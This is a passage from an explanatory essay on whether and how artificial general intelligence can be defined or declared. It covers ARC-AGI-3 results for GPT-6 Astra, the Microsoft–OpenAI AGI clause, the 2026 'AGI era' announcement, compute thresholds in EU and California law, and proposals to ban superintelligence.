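The last column of the table shows why the effects might still be gradual. A person who fixes the failed steps gains something from every improvement. In a published conversation with Yudkowsky, the researcher Richard Ngo argued that people will always be filling in whatever AI can't do, which should smooth out its impact. Ngo thinks culture was a sharp threshold for human ancestors partly because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this smoothing would happen, but took it as a reason to expect little economic impact until AI can bypass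 the human economy altogether. So they mainly disagree about what happens when AI no longer needs people to fill the gaps.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, puts the threshold in learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games has a lot of skill but doesn't show much intelligence. Chollet considers people general because they can quickly learn tasks that nobody prepared them for.

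Efficiency is a matter of degree, but Chollet also proposes a threshold. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The standard for "easy" is loose. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that, for the second generation of the tests, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two solved it, so a task could qualify even if most of the people who tried it failed.

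The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, consists of simple games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* later reported 62.7% for Astra with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

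With the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. Astra's standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed, but with the adapted setup it never fell below 96.7%. OpenAI had already found, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the same two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of what looks like a jump in ability can therefore come from how testers connect a model to a test, although even 62.7% is a large rise from less than 1%.

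Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels with the adapted setup. ARC Prize saw a pattern closer to all-or-nothing, in which a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even in games it could solve. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, far more than human play. ARC Prize paid its human players at most about $18 a game, so the same money would have paid for more than a thousand games, and ARC-AGI-3 has far fewer than that.

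ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" but did not call Astra AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard setup. That requirement is debatable, since the human players didn't have to rely on written notes to remember their reasoning. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing AI with people, though the standard one seems fairer for comparing companies.

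Passing ARC-AGI-3 removes one example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI. Others may remain, so no single result could establish that a system has met Chollet's test. People would have to become convinced gradually as they looked for new examples and failed to find any, much as in Legg's proposal to have teams search for weaknesses for months.

ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI improving itself. Most people can't do AI research, and few make important discoveries, so a system that failed these tests might be falling short of exceptional people, a different standard from the one Chollet set.

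### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes the strongest claim for an all-or-nothing threshold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to create an explanation of anything that anyone could explain, and that a mind either has this ability or lacks it. In his view, today's AI might keep improving at its tasks without coming any closer to AGI, because AGI would need a different kind of program.

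Deutsch supports the idea of a sudden step with examples of what he calls the jump to universality. People can write any whole number with ten digits if a digit's value depends on its position, whereas with Roman numerals they have to keep inventing symbols as the numbers grow. A fairly small change to a notation made for everyday counting removed the limit on the numbers it could express. Similarly, once a computer can carry out a certain basic set of operations, it can run any program, given enough time and memory.

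Critics focus on the qualification about time and memory. Yudkowsky points out that an immortal person who can't understand linear algebra could still simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, carrying out the right computation without understanding any of it. Deutsch claims more than this for people, since creating an explanation involves understanding it, so the universality of computers can't establish his claim by itself. Yudkowsky doubts that people are universal in this stronger sense. He says they have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and thinks that a mind able to rewrite its own code to suit each new problem would be more general still.

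Even if Deutsch is right about people, minds with the same ability in principle could differ vastly in practice. *Are human brains universal?* considers an AI with a much larger working memory, which might grasp abstractions too big for a human brain and solve in a reasonable time problems that would take people centuries. It still doubts that this gap would be as large as the one between chimpanzees and people. That is a fair defence of Deutsch's threshold as a fact about minds, but the threshold would be little help to an employer choosing between systems that differed this much in speed.

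The threshold is also difficult to observe. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. The company was puzzled that the same model did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 with the official setup. Someone who thinks a mind either can or can't create explanations has to say which result counts and why the other doesn't, whereas someone using a graded profile can record both.

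### A line already crossed

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also believe in a threshold but think language models are past it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), they argue that a narrow system does only the tasks its engineers planned for, whereas the leading language models can attempt almost any task people can put into words. The models cover many topics, tasks and languages, work with images as well as text, and can pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare them with ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945, which was slow and unreliable by later standards but was the same kind of machine as its successors.

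Earlier that year, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft had made a weaker claim about GPT-4. After trying an early version on problems in mathematics, coding, law, medicine and other fields, they called it an early and still incomplete form of AGI in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. By 2026 some academics had dropped that qualification. In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no person has either, and that current models have it by the standards people normally apply to one another.

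*General intelligence*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, gives some support to the idea that a weak system could already be general. A mind could in theory learn a very wide variety of things while being worse than people at most of them. It is easy to confuse generality with human-level performance because people are the only known example of general intelligence.

Morris and colleagues agree that generality is essential, but reply that a system must also perform well. A model that can attempt mathematics and programming but often gets them wrong is not yet general enough. This is why they put the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest level of AGI. The ten-step example strengthens their point, because a system that can attempt every step may still finish hardly any tasks.

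Early in 2026, before Astra, Todd listed things that AI still did worse than almost everyone, including running a project that lasts more than a couple of days and learning from experience over several weeks. Some people said that the raw intelligence was there and only needed the right software around it. Todd replied that building that software is a large part of the challenge. OpenAI has since built it, at least for ARC-AGI-3. Todd also worried that saying AGI is already here makes people complacent, because if this is AGI and life goes on much as before, they may stop expecting anything more dramatic.

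Astra has strengthened the case that the threshold has been crossed, though it is not reliable at everything. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collected Astra's results in September, including 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer software and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automated work. The society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalized and checked the proof.

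## Declaring AGI in public, in contracts and in law

Astra's uneven results don't settle what anyone would need before announcing that AGI had arrived. On a graded scale, the announcement has to name a level and a test. "This system is Competent AGI", in the terms of Morris and colleagues, can be checked once the speaker adds which tasks the system did and which people it outperformed. If AGI is a threshold, the announcement can be shorter, but somebody needs the authority to make it and other people need a way to challenge it. Nobody has that authority for AGI in general, as registrars do for births and marriages, but for almost seven years Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract under which somebody had to have it.

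### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

When Microsoft made its first investment, of $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power. Microsoft could use whatever came before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. According to The Decoder, the clause was meant to keep world-changing technology from ending up with only one profit-driven company.

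Accounts differ on how Microsoft felt about the clause. The Information reported that its executives had few reservations in 2019, because people in the industry thought AGI was a fantasy. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that some executives never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse. In either case, vagueness suited both companies, because a precise definition would have started an argument that neither needed to have yet. OpenAI could say that its mission came before its investor's interests, and Microsoft got the technology in return for a promise that it didn't expect to matter.

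In 2023 the companies added a financial test for "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors could claim, about $100 billion according to documents described in a report that Willison quotes. The AI had to be capable of earning this money but didn't have to have earned it, though Microsoft had to approve the method for working that out. That distinction made a large practical difference because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out.

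A dollar figure depends on a company's business as well as on what its AI can do, even though it looks more precise than "most economically valuable work". The same model might be worth $100 billion to the only company that had it, and far less if five rivals sold something similar. The figure also rose after 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, which raised the standard for AGI.

In July 2024, OpenAI showed employees its own graded scale of five levels, which The Decoder listed as chatbots, human-level reasoners, agents that can take actions, innovators, and AI that can do the work of an entire organization. Fortune (2024) noted that it was unclear which level would count as AGI. In June 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had drafted but not published a paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which WIRED's sources said could hamper a declaration of AGI. OpenAI told WIRED that the paper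 was an early attempt at terminology, not scientific research.

A published scale could make it harder for a company to declare AGI. Suppose OpenAI had published one, placed its best model on the second level, and declared AGI a few months later. Microsoft's lawyers could have asked what had changed and why the three higher levels didn't matter. They would have had much less to argue with if there were no published scale.

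By then OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure as a more conventional company, and the clause gave it a lot of leverage in negotiations. Altman suggested that AGI was within sight. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring it on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, although such an agent could be quite narrow. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed this sort of milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% annual growth in the world economy. At that rate the economy would double in about seven years, rather than the 23 or so it takes at roughly its usual 3%. Each company favoured a test that suited its position, with OpenAI's possibly months away and Microsoft's possibly decades. The two companies also discussed replacing "AGI" with "superintelligence", which would have moved the threshold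 further off without making it clearer.

Under the agreement of October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had published no definition, criteria or list of panel members. It also found the arrangement hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own view of AGI as gradual.

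With a panel, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own. But sitting on a panel won't make experts agree on a verdict if they disagree about what AGI means. Agüera y Arcas would presumably have voted yes on the first day, and Bach no. The choice of members could therefore have decided the outcome, unless the contract gave them a definition to apply. The companies had a contractual definition, which they said in February 2026 was unchanged, but they didn't publish it.

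The new agreement also made less depend on the verdict, and in April 2026 the companies removed it from the main terms altogether.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Whether that licence is exclusive | Yes, until AGI | No |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
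| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

OpenAI (2026) said the payments would now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and gave greater predictability as a reason for the change. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, argues that OpenAI gave up the clause to sell its models through Amazon's cloud service, where Anthropic had been winning customers. OpenAI also got a cap on its payments, which would help it go public. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue and no longer had to worry that a declaration would cut it off.

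Dates work well in a contract because nobody can dispute whether 2032 has arrived. But the clause was originally meant to detect AGI, and a date can't do that. If OpenAI builds a world-changing system in 2028, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for four more years, and a licence that depends only on the date gives Microsoft no reason to ask whether the system is safe to commercialize.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

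Four months later, OpenAI could call a model AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft. At a press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The briefing ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a plainer version, "I think we're there", and an invitation to readers to decide for themselves.

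Brockman's colleague Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Huang was not a neutral judge, because Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI. AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

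Brockman could have used an existing definition. His 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI had also defined AGI in its Charter and with the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Any of these definitions would have let outsiders argue about evidence. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, says that even these definitions are too loose. What counts as "economically valuable", for example, depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward.

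Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would refute a claim that Astra matches people at everything, but not a claim that it has reached a level defined by most tasks. Walsh also doubted that there will ever be a single test of general intelligence, because it covers so much.

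A declaration can be specific without settling what AGI is. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. People may disagree with the choice of tasks or the number eight, but they can check whether a system has passed. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took a similar approach in 2025 when they set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. Outsiders could hold them to the goal if the definition comes before the result.

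In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Altman said AGI no longer seemed like "a moment in time" and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived. On that view, "the AGI era" is easier to defend than "AGI arrived on Thursday", since an era can have a vague beginning. But the headlines still presented it as an event. Siegler complained that the announcement made it sound as though the whole world would change overnight, when nothing would.

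### What laws and safety rules use instead

Brockman's statement didn't create any legal duty either. Constantin points out that the American government's pre-release review of new models is voluntary and isn't a form of approval, and that the European Commission can use its own powers to evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Those powers don't depend on whether anyone calls the model AGI.

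Legislators have mostly chosen to count computation. A common approximation for the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data would take about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The developer knows these numbers before training starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

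The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks". The developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also use computation as a guide to generality, treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

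California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. Developers of models above it must publish information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one.

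Computation is a poor measure of ability, though, and it gets worse with time. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations could be matched with $10^{24}$ a little over two years later, and the newer model would fall below the European threshold. Training computation also leaves out the computation a model does when people use it, which made a large difference to Astra's standard score on ARC-AGI-3.

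AI companies' safety frameworks therefore use capability thresholds, each defined by a dangerous ability. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI said its Astra model had reached this level. It released the model to selected business users first, planned a version with extra safeguards for paying ChatGPT subscribers, and blocked the most advanced cyber abilities in both versions.

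The "Critical" rating changed what OpenAI did with Astra, and the AGI label apparently didn't. The rating is also easier for outsiders to check. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and said this supported the rating. But a company can change a threshold it set itself, and tests can miss some of a model's abilities. A capability threshold also covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, which is a serious gap if general intelligence brings new ones.

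### Banning superintelligence before it exists

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is meant to address that gap. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and also systems with certain "precursor" traits, because a ban on superintelligence alone might not apply until it was too late to enforce. The bill has not become law, and the magazine Reason argued in November that it would criminalize AI that people already use.

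A precursor trait has to appear early enough for regulators to act, and it has to be missing from the systems that legislators want to keep legal. Recursive self-improvement, which Casar wants Congress to ban in a narrower law, shows how hard it is to meet both requirements. An OpenAI researcher said at the Astra briefing that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. If "AI that builds better AI" includes such help, the ban would cover methods that OpenAI has already used. If it includes only AI that designs and trains its successor with no human involvement, a developer could stay within the law by keeping one engineer in the process and automating almost everything else.

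So the trait, like general ability, is a matter of degree, and legislators would still have to choose a cut-off. For example, they could limit the share of research decisions that AI makes without human approval. The limit would be arbitrary, as the voting age is, but inspectors could look in a company's records for evidence that it had been exceeded, which they couldn't do with a limit on "superintelligence".

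Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype, think looking for the right line is a mistake. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that a declaration of AGI wouldn't help businesses plan or governments decide what to do. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone at the first nuclear test could see that the bomb worked, and its military importance was immediate. A new AI model affects the economy only after companies have built products with it, reorganized work around them and dealt with legal obstacles, which can take decades. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. Even a very capable system can't empty a bank's accounts without access to them, so governments can reduce the danger by controlling access.

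The fate of the Microsoft clause fits their argument well, since two companies with billions of dollars at stake found a date more useful than AGI. Their point about slow adoption is less convincing for harm than for economic growth. A hospital may need years to adopt a new model, but a criminal can use the model to break into the hospital's network before then. This is a good reason to have thresholds for specific abilities like hacking, but not yet a reason to have one for AGI.

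People who expect a sudden and dangerous jump agree that nobody will be able to identify the line in time, and conclude that AI developers should stop well short of it. Suppose, using an invented range, that the danger begins somewhere between $10^{25}$ and $10^{29}$ operations, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the line. A legal limit of $10^{26}$ would leave a one-in-four chance that a permitted model could cross the line, while a limit of $10^{24}$ would leave no chance. Uncertainty about where the line is can therefore justify a stricter limit, if crossing it would be catastrophic and irreversible.

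Researchers at MIRI proposed such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Their draft treaty would prohibit training runs of more than $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Those laws allow models above their thresholds but attach duties to them. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training another model on that scale, let alone on Astra's.

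To enforce the limit, governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 of these chips would need about five years to carry out $10^{24}$ operations, so a secret cluster below that size would make only slow progress.

A fixed cap would become less safe as algorithms improved. If better algorithms keep halving the computation required every eight months, the invented range would fall to between $10^{23}$ and $10^{27}$ in about four and a half years, and a model just under the cap would again have a one-in-four chance of crossing the threshold. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Governments would have to control research as well as chips, which is much harder, and give up the benefits of larger models to avoid a threshold that may not exist.
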